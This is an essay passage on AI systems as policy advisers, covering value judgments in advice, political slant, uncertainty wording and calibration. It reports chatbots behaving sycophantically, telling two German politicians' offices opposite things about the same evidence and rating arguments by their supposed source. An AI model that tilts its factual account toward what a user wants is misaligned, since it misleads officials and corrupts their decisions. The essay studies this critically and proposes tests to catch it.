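| Description | Average feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | about 4.50 |
| AI that is hard to contest | 5.36 |
| AI that government depends on | 5.43 |
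| AI that is hard to assess | 5.43 |

When a risk was included, trust in AI fell below trust in human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

The experiment's design partly explains the size of these effects. One of the two questions about trust was whether government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text praising AI's efficiency was likely to raise the score. The description of human officials had no added paragraph about their faults, though many people find a tax office hard to understand or challenge. A fairer comparison would warn participants about the faults of both AI and officials. The experiment also concerned routine administration, and people may feel differently about a minister who consults AI on a bill.

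People felt less in control even when they read only about benefits. They may have assumed that the AI was opaque, but the result fits Danaher's complaint about exclusion, which good performance does not remove. No participant read about a fully explained AI, so the experiment can't show how much explanation would help. Researchers could test this by separately varying whether participants can see the AI's reasoning and whether parliament can overrule the AI.

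Information seems to affect people's views on the public use of AI more than personal experience does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Having an algorithmic boss affected their job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary did change those views. Sceptics who read about AI's greater accuracy and consistency became more supportive, while reading about risks such as racial bias reduced support.

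A government could therefore raise support for AI by publicising its benefits and saying little about its risks. That support would not meet Estlund's requirement, which depends on whether reasonable people *could* accept the arrangement, not on how many approve of it in a survey. The support might also not last, since Margalit and Raviv found that people revise their opinions when they learn about the risks.

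## Value judgments inside policy advice

Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens set the aims and experts find the means, works only if advisers can supply facts without deciding what matters. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, moral and political values may guide which problems scientists study and how they treat people in experiments, but not how they weigh evidence. If advisers can meet the ideal, a minister can get her facts from an AI system and her aims from voters. The main argument against the ideal starts from the observation that evidence is never complete.

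### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot reach conclusions without making moral judgments:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
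4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as scientists.

We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk."

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, turns this into an argument about duty, and Brown sets out its premises in *For Values in Science*. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, including a duty to consider the predictable results of their mistakes, as a careful driver does. If a mistake could kill people or put them out of work, considering its results means judging how much those lives and jobs matter. Values therefore have a proper role in how scientists handle evidence when mistakes could have such results.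 The argument doesn't apply where nobody could foresee practical harm from an error.

Douglas shows that these judgments can arise long before the final conclusion. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer they showed. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks exaggerating dioxin's danger, which could lead to costly and needless regulation, while not counting it risks leaving people exposed to a real danger. Maine relied partly on an industry-sponsored re-examination when it weakened its water-quality standards.

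### One estimate, two recommendations

Suppose that a government is considering a restriction on a solvent that may cause cancer. The restriction would cost 2 billion. If the hazard is real, it would avert a loss, and if not, it would achieve nothing. A government that wants the best result on average should act when the probability of the hazard, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost:

probability × loss > cost, or probability > cost / loss

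An AI advisor estimates that there is a 20% chance that the hazard is real. Two ministers accept this figure but value the loss differently:

| | Minister A | Minister B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loss | 20 billion | 5 billion |
| Probability needed to justify acting | 10% | 40% |
| Average loss averted, at 20% | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| Conclusion | Restrict | Do not restrict |

Suppose the ministers agree on every fact, including that the solvent would kill 2,000 people if it is hazardous. Minister A would spend up to 10 million to prevent one death, and Minister B up to 2.5 million. The 20% estimate, the 2,000 deaths and the 2 billion cost are factual claims that later evidence could show to be wrong, but no study of the solvent could show how much a government should spend to prevent a death.

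The formula also contains value judgments. It treats a guaranteed cost of 2 billion as equivalent to a 10% chance of losing 20 billion, though a cautious government might pay more than 2 billion to avoid that risk. It gives a cost to a poor household the same weight as an equal cost to a chemical company.

If the AI advisor replies that the evidence does not justify a restriction, it has applied a threshold above 20% without saying so. A minister who shares Minister A's values would get the wrong recommendation, and checking the facts in the reply would not reveal the problem.

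### Whether advisers can just report the probability

The obvious remedy is to report only the 20%. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor needs to be surer that it is safe before injecting a child than a vet does before injecting a pet monkey. Both can use the same probability, even though no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits them both.

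Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view.

Douglas adds that researchers would have to trace the effect of every doubtful choice on the final figure, and they often lack the information to do this. Studies of causes of death, for instance, often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong. In the solvent example, counting the doubtful slides as tumours might raise the estimate from 20% to 45%, which would lead both ministers to restrict the solvent, while leaving them out might lower it to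 8%, and neither minister would restrict it.

The philosopher Gregor Betz offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's reply. If scientists cannot defend a precise probability, they can give a range, say only that something is possible, or state what follows from each assumption. They can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the ordinary facts that governments rely on. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its writers how to match their wording to the evidence.

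Brown replies that weaker claims are safer but less useful. "The solvent may or may not cause cancer" is certainly true but doesn't help a minister. Someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, and the right balance depends on the consequences of giving the minister too little information or the wrong information. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC faces this problem. Steele likewise argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons. For example, an adviser who has to describe risks as "low", "medium" or "high" must decide which word fits a 20% risk.

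Both sides are partly right. If the doubtful choices move the estimate only between 15% and 30%, Minister A should restrict the solvent and Minister B should not at any estimate in that range, so Jeffrey's remedy works well enough. If the choices move it between 8% and 45%, both ministers' decisions depend on how someone read the slides, and the ministers need to know that. As with the debt spreadsheet, an AI advisor that has the data could recalculate the estimate under each reading, but it could not do so for choices the original researchers never recorded.

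*Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* argues that the case for letting values influence scientists' claims does not extend to public communication, and that there are moral and political reasons to keep values out of it. A general-purpose chatbot is in a similar position to a scientist addressing the public, because its users include ministers with different values and people who disagree with them. Unlike the scientist, the chatbot can ask each user how she values the loss at stake.

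### What "best" means

Many requests for advice contain a value question that nobody notices. Helming and Marsh illustrate this in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, with an official who asks for the best way to reduce traffic congestion in cities. One answer recommends charging drivers at busy times, because it is efficient and raises money for public transport. Another recommends expanding public transport, because it serves people of all incomes. Both answers are defensible, but "best" means most efficient in one and fairest in the other.

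In the example, the official gets the first answer from a plain question and the second after asking how to limit costs for low-income commuters. The dialogue is invented, so it doesn't show how often real chatbots put efficiency first by default. Still, an official who asked only the plain question could check every figure in the reply without learning that it depended on a political judgment she hadn't made.

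The facts in the two answers also need checking. According to the first, charging cuts peak traffic by 15% to 25%, and according to the second, public transport "addresses the root cause". If the charge cut traffic by only 2%, it might not even be the efficient choice. The official therefore needs to know what each policy would achieve and which outcome each answer treats as most important.

### Advice that changes with the reader

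The earlier example of a chatbot reversing its advice for different German politicians came from a request containing two emails. AlgorithmWatch wrote one in the name of the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the other in the name of the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both asked what the evidence "most strongly supports" on AI regulation. The chatbot told Esken's office that the case for strong regulation was better supported, and told Merz's office that the case for caution was better supported. It expressed medium confidence both times.

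The emails differed in more than the politician's name. Esken's office said it favoured strong regulation and feared that a few companies would dominate the market, while Merz's office worried about the burden on business. The instructions also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore cannot show whether the name, the party or the stated worries caused the reversal. It does show that asking for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty did not prevent the reversal.

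The chatbot may have adopted each office's priorities without saying so. It could reasonably have told Esken's office that strong regulation looks better *if* the main aim is to stop a few companies dominating the market. Instead, its replies presented two incompatible conclusions as findings about the same evidence. AlgorithmWatch does not name the model. In other cases, the chatbot recognised that the request was pushing it towards a conclusion.

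The supposed source of an argument can also affect how a model rates it. When AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power, the same text scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university economics institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model judged that the foundation was unlikely to make this argument, and gave it a lower score.

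These ratings came from an audit that Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes as exploratory. It consisted of 26 runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, usually with all the sources in one conversation, so an earlier answer could have influenced a later one. In eight runs the ratings did not change at all. A larger study, which Loi registered in advance, collected 2,976 ratings and put each question in a separate request. Its clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy:

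| Argument | Under the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Under the name of College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The gap appeared only on the argument that nobody would expect from an anti-war group, whereas a general preference for Republicans would have raised their score equally on both arguments. Effects varied between systems and were small for GPT-4o. Newer models may be improving on some related tests. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the answers of five newer models depended much less on how a moral view was worded and who was said to hold it. According to *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels showing the source of an argument bias people's judgments of faulty reasoning more than those of LLMs.

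Loi argues that ignoring sources altogether would be a mistake. If a conservative institute departs from its usual position to support a carbon tax, that may be evidence that the case for the tax is strong. In one audit run, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned this way and raised an argument's score. A brief should therefore say separately whether the argument is sound, whether the organisation really made it, and whether the organisation is reliable, because a single score doesn't show which of these the model is judging.

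### Why a system would tilt its advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a mathematical model of sycophancy about politics. The AI in the model knows more than the user about a fact that affects her decision. It aims both to be accurate and to make her feel well off, so it has an incentive to tilt its message towards what she would like to believe.

A user who understands this incentive can correct for part of the bias. Suppose a minister hopes a rent cap will work. If the chatbot always adds 10 percentage points to the true probability, she can subtract them. But if it reports 65% whether the true figure is 50% or 60%, she cannot tell which is correct. In the model, the AI's messages also become less responsive to the facts, so even a sophisticated user learns less. A naive user mistakes the flattery for information, so her political preferences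 distort her factual beliefs.

The model predicts that people who already know more will get more informative and less distorted advice. If that is right, a housing specialist would get better advice than a new minister, who needs it more. Distortion matters most when a person's hopes and expectations differ, as when a minister wants a rent cap to work but suspects it won't.

This is a theory about incentives, not a measurement of real chatbots. Egorov and Sonin expect naive users to become more polarised, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ordinary chatbot use brought choices closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may take flattery into account. The theory also leads to a better test than the two emails. Testers should vary what the user wants separately from what she believes. For example, they could send four requests, one for each combination of a minister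 wanting or not wanting a rent cap and expecting or not expecting it to work. The differences between the replies can show how far the AI responds to the facts, even if the testers cannot change the facts.

### Measuring political slant

A chatbot can favour one side even if it gives every user the same answer. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 LLMs with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. They had the models vote on bills, decide court cases and answer 46 survey questions about policy.

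On congressional votes, most models fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale but were liberal on civil rights. On the survey questions, however, every model was on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

An overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Mistral Large, for instance, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. An interior ministry would learn little from the model's average about its advice on policing.

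Aldahoul and colleagues also looked for the source of the slant by comparing three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training, and all three were close to the average strong Democrat after it. At least for these three models, decisions about that training therefore seem to matter more than the text they first learned from.

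These tests required one-word answers, often from a model told to pretend to be a voter. The answers were fairly similar without that instruction. However, a policy brief with arguments on both sides might show less slant, or show it more subtly. The scale is also American, and a position on public healthcare that is left-wing in the United States may be ordinary in Britain. There is no agreed definition of political neutrality to settle which scale to use.

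Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in LLMs' answers on contentious topics, and that prompts could make many models more neutral. But the model may not be the only cause of bias. APARC, a research centre at Stanford, describes an experiment during Japan's election in February 2026, in which five models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could find. A government tool that searches a chosen set of documents could have the same problem, so testers should examine the documents as well as the model.

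### Four remedies and what they miss

An AI advisor can give **conditional advice**, which states the value judgment on which a recommendation depends. In the solvent example, at a probability of 20%, the advice would be to restrict the solvent if the minister values averting the loss at more than 10 billion, and otherwise not to. With 2,000 deaths at stake, that is 5 million per death, a figure the minister can defend or reject in parliament. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* supports a similar principle for the public, arguing that AI companies should let users make informed choices about a model's political slant rather than quietly personalise its advice.

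The objection to conditional advice, which gives a recommendation for each set of values, is that most policies involve many value judgments. Six questions with two possible answers each produce 64 combinations, and no minister will read 64 recommendations. The advisor must choose a few to mention, and that choice also reflects values. A minister may also work backwards from the policy she wants to the values that justify it, but she would still have to state those values, and opponents could ask whether she applies them elsewhere. Conditional advice is best used to identify the one or two value judgments that, if made differently, would reverse the recommendation.

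Roger Pielke, a political scientist, uses the term "honest broker" for an adviser who offers a range of options and leaves the final choice to the minister. But the minister can't choose an option that isn't on the list, and adding an extreme option can make another look moderate. Helming and Marsh suggest that officials list the people affected and the main trade-offs before they open the chatbot, then mark whatever they add afterwards. A colleague can then see whether the chatbot changed the officials' view of the problem. This takes perhaps half an hour and also reveals affected people the officials forgot.

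An AI advisor could instead adopt **the elected government's stated aims**, as permanent officials do. This has a democratic justification, since voters chose the government, not the developer who trained the model. But governments' aims are often vague or in conflict. A party can promise both cheaper housing and protection for the countryside without specifying how many fields to build on. If the AI fills the gap, it makes the political choice while appearing only to carry out the government's wishes. A parliamentary research service also shouldn't use the government's aims when it advises the opposition.

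Telling a chatbot about the government's aims can also distort its account of the facts, as the replies to the two German offices suggest. Departments can reduce this risk by first asking what each policy would do, without mentioning the minister or her aims. They can then ask the chatbot, in a separate request, to apply the aims to those findings. If the second reply changes any of the findings, an official should ask why.

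Officials can look for hidden influences with **swap tests**, in which they change one feature of a request, such as the politician's party, and compare the answers. Helming and Marsh recommend doing the same with the names of sources, then judging the claim with no name attached. Since a chatbot's answers vary by chance, testers should send each version several times before attributing a difference to the change.

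A swap test catches only the influences that someone thinks to test. A chatbot that gives the same slanted answer to everyone will pass. Some differences are legitimate, because a recommendation should change when the minister's values do. In the solvent example, the two ministers should get opposite recommendations but the same 20% figure. Testers therefore need to separate the factual findings from the recommendation before they compare answers.

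I would not expect any one of these remedies to be enough.

### Why moral advice is different

A minister might ask an AI how much preventing a death is worth, and believe the answer. Many philosophers think this differs importantly from deferring to the AI on next year's inflation. It sounds normal for her to say that she expects inflation to fall because forecasters told her so, but odd to say that tenants' security matters more than new building because a chatbot told her so, even if the chatbot is right.

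Unlike a forecaster, a moral adviser has no track record that a minister can check. Reasonable people also disagree about moral questions after hearing the same arguments, so the minister cannot look for an expert consensus without first deciding whose moral judgment counts.

Another reason concerns understanding. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish deference, such as believing someone who tells you that it is raining, from what they call inspiration, such as looking for yourself when someone points to the window. Someone who only defers on a moral question may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and so not know what to do when the next case is slightly different. Landes and colleagues also argue that deference does not improve a person's motives, and that people who rely on it may lose the skill of moral reasoning.

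They are concerned with making people morally better, which is not the purpose of policy advice. A tenant facing eviction may care more about whether a minister's decision is fair than about whether making it improved the minister's character. The loss of understanding matters more in politics, because a minister has to answer for her priorities and apply them to cases the AI never considered. If she adopts the AI's priorities without reasons of her own, its developer may end up deciding, through its training choices, what voters elected her to decide.

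Deference on moral questions can still be sensible. Someone who knows she is prejudiced against a group may do better to trust a fair-minded friend about how to treat its members. Much advice that seems moral is actually factual. A minister who learns from an AI that a rent cap would mostly benefit high earners may judge the cap unfair, but that judgment is her own.

Landes and colleagues recommend systems that question users, much like Jäger's "Socratic" authorities. In the solvent example, such a system could point out that Minister B would spend only 2.5 million to prevent a death from cancer, although she recently approved a road-safety scheme that costs 10 million for each death it prevents. It could ask what justifies the difference. She might reply that most of the road victims are children, or that the solvent's users accept the risk knowingly, or she might realise she has no reason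 and change her mind. She can learn from the question without treating the system as a moral authority, though its designers still influence her by choosing which inconsistencies it raises.

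## How advice should state uncertainty

Both ministers in the solvent example accept the AI advisor's estimate of a 20% chance that the hazard is real. A single percentage like this can hide several kinds of uncertainty:

- **Uncertainty about a quantity** concerns the true value of a number. For example, official statisticians estimated that British unemployment fell by 119,000 in the year to early 2019, give or take 96,000.
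- **Uncertainty about the model** concerns whether the method of getting from evidence to conclusion is right. Liver tumours in rats may be a poor guide to cancer in factory workers.
- **Uncertainty about the question** concerns whether a correct answer would help. If factories would replace the solvent with something more toxic, the minister also needs to know about the replacement.

Examining more rats would narrow the margin of error, but it wouldn't show whether rats are the right animal to study or whether the minister asked about the right chemical. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) says that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty about the model.

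### Scales for climate science and intelligence

The IPCC guidance separates the probability of a finding from the quality of the evidence for it. Its likelihood scale assigns a probability range to each of seven phrases. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much experts agree (low, medium or high).

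Confidence on this scale is separate from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An adviser who says "50%" about a benefit that nobody has studied may only mean that she doesn't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell writers not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Where evidence is limited and experts disagree, writers should say so and give no probability.

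The same phrase can mean very different odds to different people, even those who agreed to use it. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds this meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* answering that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

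Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain". He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to add an adjective to it. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. The scheme never became official in his time. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found much disagreement about the meaning of most terms other than "probable" and its near equivalents.

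British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale of terms to express probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) pairs this scale with a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence in the analysis. One term on the scale, "realistic possibility", breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possibility" with an adjective.

| IPCC | Probability | British intelligence | Probability |
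|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 5% or less |

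A British intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". An LLM has probably learned from both kinds of report, as well as from millions of people who use the words loosely. A minister who reads "likely" in a chatbot's brief can't know which meaning applies unless the brief gives a number.

### How readers take the words

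Even readers who have the official definitions often misread phrases such as "very likely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its writers meant. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. For "very unlikely", which means under 10%, the median answer was 33%.

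Some volunteers could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, which helped only a little. Printing the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more. The share of answers outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41%, and the median answer for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. Many readers still misunderstood the terms, but adding the numbers takes almost no effort.

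*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the writers intended. Budescu recommends moving the boundaries towards ordinary usage and always printing a range beside the phrase. The British scale already follows part of this advice, since its designers tried to match what an average reader understands by each term.

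Vaguely defined events cause a separate problem. The IPCC once called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely, but readers could disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. An AI brief that gives a 70% chance of "a significant fall in housebuilding" has the same fault, because nobody could later say whether the forecast was right.

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

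Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range around it, or a note that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

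Across the experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The vague sentence also reduced trust in the people who produced the number by 0.21, but the range had no detectable effect on trust in them. In a further test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. A range made the figure seem less certain without measurably reducing trust in it or in the statisticians.

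In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Their example was the share of people in their seventies with COVID-19 who needed hospital care, about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. A small loss of trust in such a number is reasonable, since the true figure could be twice as high. However, the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 8% and 20% of participants in earlier studies took ranges as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, though more took them as a sign of honesty and competence.

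These participants were members of the public, so ministers may react differently. Still, the results are evidence against using the standard warning that a chatbot may make mistakes. Like the vague sentence in the experiments, that warning gives readers a reason for doubt without indicating how much to doubt or which claims to check.

### Misplaced reassurance at L'Aquila

In early 2009, months of small tremors alarmed people around L'Aquila in central Italy, and a local amateur was predicting a large earthquake using a method that geologists rejected. A commission of experts met on 31 March to assess the evidence. That day Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, said on television that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. Scientific American's *Faulty Justice* reports that when a reporter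 asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he recommended a Montepulciano.

Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors said that 29 of them had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeals court cleared the experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

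The prosecution's case was about reassurance, although people often say the scientists were tried for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. De Bernardinis recorded the interview a few hours before the experts met, so he could not have been reporting their conclusions. Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction* adds that his claim does not appear in the minutes of the meeting, and that seismologists later called it scientifically unfounded.

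An honest statement would have been harder to write. According to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, earthquake probabilities can vary over orders of magnitude in the short term but usually stay below 1% a day. Suppose the chance of a major earthquake rises from 1 in 100,000 a day to 1 in 1,000. The risk is now a hundred times higher, but there is still a 99.9% chance that no major earthquake will happen tomorrow. A resident of an old stone house might sensibly sleep outdoors after hearing that the risk had risen a hundredfold, but stay in bed after hearing only the 99.9% figure.

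When an official asks a chatbot to turn a technical assessment into a calming public statement, the chatbot could change "very unlikely" to "no danger", because the two sound similar and the second is more calming. Before the statement is released, someone should compare each reassuring sentence with the probability in the original assessment. For rare disasters, officials should also state how far the risk has risen above its usual level.

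### Calibration and the Brier score

An adviser's stated probabilities help only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the claims prove true. For example, about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% should be correct. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, penalises poor calibration.

Suppose that two advisers each make ten claims and are right about eight. One says "80%" every time and the other says "99%":

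| | Says 80% | Says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each true claim | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| Penalty for each false claim | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.99² = 0.9801 |
| Total for eight true and two false | 1.6 | 1.961 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.196 |

The small difference between the two advisers' scores can be expensive. Suppose both advisers predict that each of ten new programmes will run without a serious failure, one with 80% confidence and the other with 99%, and two programmes fail. A failure costs 10 million, and a backup that prevents the loss costs 1 million. At 80%, the average loss without a backup is 2 million, so a minister should buy one. At 99%, it is only 100,000, so she should not. The minister who hears "80%" therefore spends 10 million on backups, while the one who hears "99%" buys none and loses 20 million.

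Ten claims are enough to cast doubt on the second adviser's 99%. If the claims were independent and each had a 99% chance of being true, two or more would be false only about 0.4% of the time. But ten claims are too few to show that the other adviser's 80% is accurate, since someone who is right only 60% of the time would get at least eight out of ten about 17% of the time. A department needs a much longer record before it relies on an adviser's stated probabilities.

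Good calibration also isn't enough. An adviser who gives all ten claims 80% is well calibrated if eight are true, but hasn't indicated which two are likely to be false. One who gave 95% to the eight true claims and 20% to the two false ones would score 0.01, and the minister could buy just two backups.

### How far to believe a chatbot's stated confidence

A chatbot will give a percentage if asked, but studies disagree about how informative it is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

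A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini, although the volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and Gemini 82.7%. Their scores were close because the Brier score depends on both being right and knowing when you may be wrong. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and states that figure as their confidence in every answer would score 0.208, so the volunteer must have been good at recognising doubtful answers. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, so its stated confidence improved its score by much less.

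How well a model's stated confidence indicates accuracy varies with the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models (2026)* found that models were usually right more often when they stated higher confidence, but that overconfidence increased as questions got harder. Models that reason step by step did better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* tested six leading models on recognising a teenager's writing, and for five of them stated confidence gave no useful sign of whether an answer was right. Some models were also consistently more confident than others. If one chatbot tells a minister it is 90% confident and another says 70%, the difference may therefore reflect only how confident each chatbot generally is.

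One explanation for poorly calibrated percentages is that a model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning (2026)* argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. The model may still contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models (2026)* found internal signals that tracked accuracy well but were almost unrelated to the stated confidence. Adjusting the output to match those signals improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This is promising for developers, but a department that uses a commercial chatbot normally has no access to these signals.

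An answer's length and wording also affect how confident users are in it. In experiments with older models, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know (2024)* found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. A chatbot could therefore help users by expressing doubt, but only when it is likely to be wrong.

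### Asking, sampling and keeping a record

Suppose an official wants to know whether more than 60% of eligible people will claim a new benefit. She can get a probability from an AI system in three ways, each of which measures something different.

She can **ask for a probability**. If the chatbot answers "85%", she has its stated confidence, with all the weaknesses just described.

She can **sample repeatedly** by asking the chatbot the same question in 20 separate conversations. If it answers yes in 17 of them, the result is also 85%, but this figure measures how consistent the answers are. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model that learned an outdated take-up rate may repeat the same error 20 times.

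She can **measure its record**. Suppose the system gave probabilities near 85% to 200 earlier claims about benefits, and 130 of them (65%) proved true. She should then treat its next "85%" as about 65%. This is the only one of the three methods that compares the system's confidence with what happened, but it takes time and applies only to similar questions and the same version of the system. If no record exists, as may be true of the effects of a rent cap, the brief should say so.

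### What an AI brief should state

The evidence above suggests five things that every important claim in an AI brief should come with. An entry on a proposed rent cap might look like this, with invented details:

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability or range | Likely (60–75%): with a 3% limit on annual rent rises, builders will complete at least 500 fewer flats by 2031 than they would without it |
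| Basis | Five studies of other cities. The range is the model's own estimate, and it has no record on questions of this kind |
| Strongest contrary evidence | One city exempted new buildings from its cap, and building there did not fall |
| What would change the answer | Exempting new buildings would reduce the probability to about 30% |
| What the search left out | Studies in other languages, the department's unpublished evaluations and anything published since June |

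The phrase and the numbers appear together because readers understand them better that way. A specific claim such as "at least 500 fewer flats by 2031" leaves little room for argument about what it means. The basis serves the same purpose as the IPCC's confidence scale. It should include where the probability came from, because readers otherwise can't tell a model's guess from a tested forecast.

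The other three entries follow the practice of intelligence analysts. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require analysts to include contrary information that significantly affects a judgment, identify critical gaps, and state, where appropriate, what would change their uncertainty. In the example, the contrary evidence is more useful to the minister than the probability because it points to a better policy. The last entry shows her officials where to look next. Software should fill in this entry from a log of the databases, dates and search terms, because a chatbot's account of what it searched may be wrong.

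The standards also call for judgments that events could prove wrong. Nobody can observe how many flats builders would have completed without the cap, so the brief should add a forecast that officials can check, such as the number of building permits next year. A probability also cannot show whether the minister asked the right question. If she mainly wants to prevent evictions, an official should notice that the entry is about flats and ask for one about evictions.

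### Whether busy readers will ignore it

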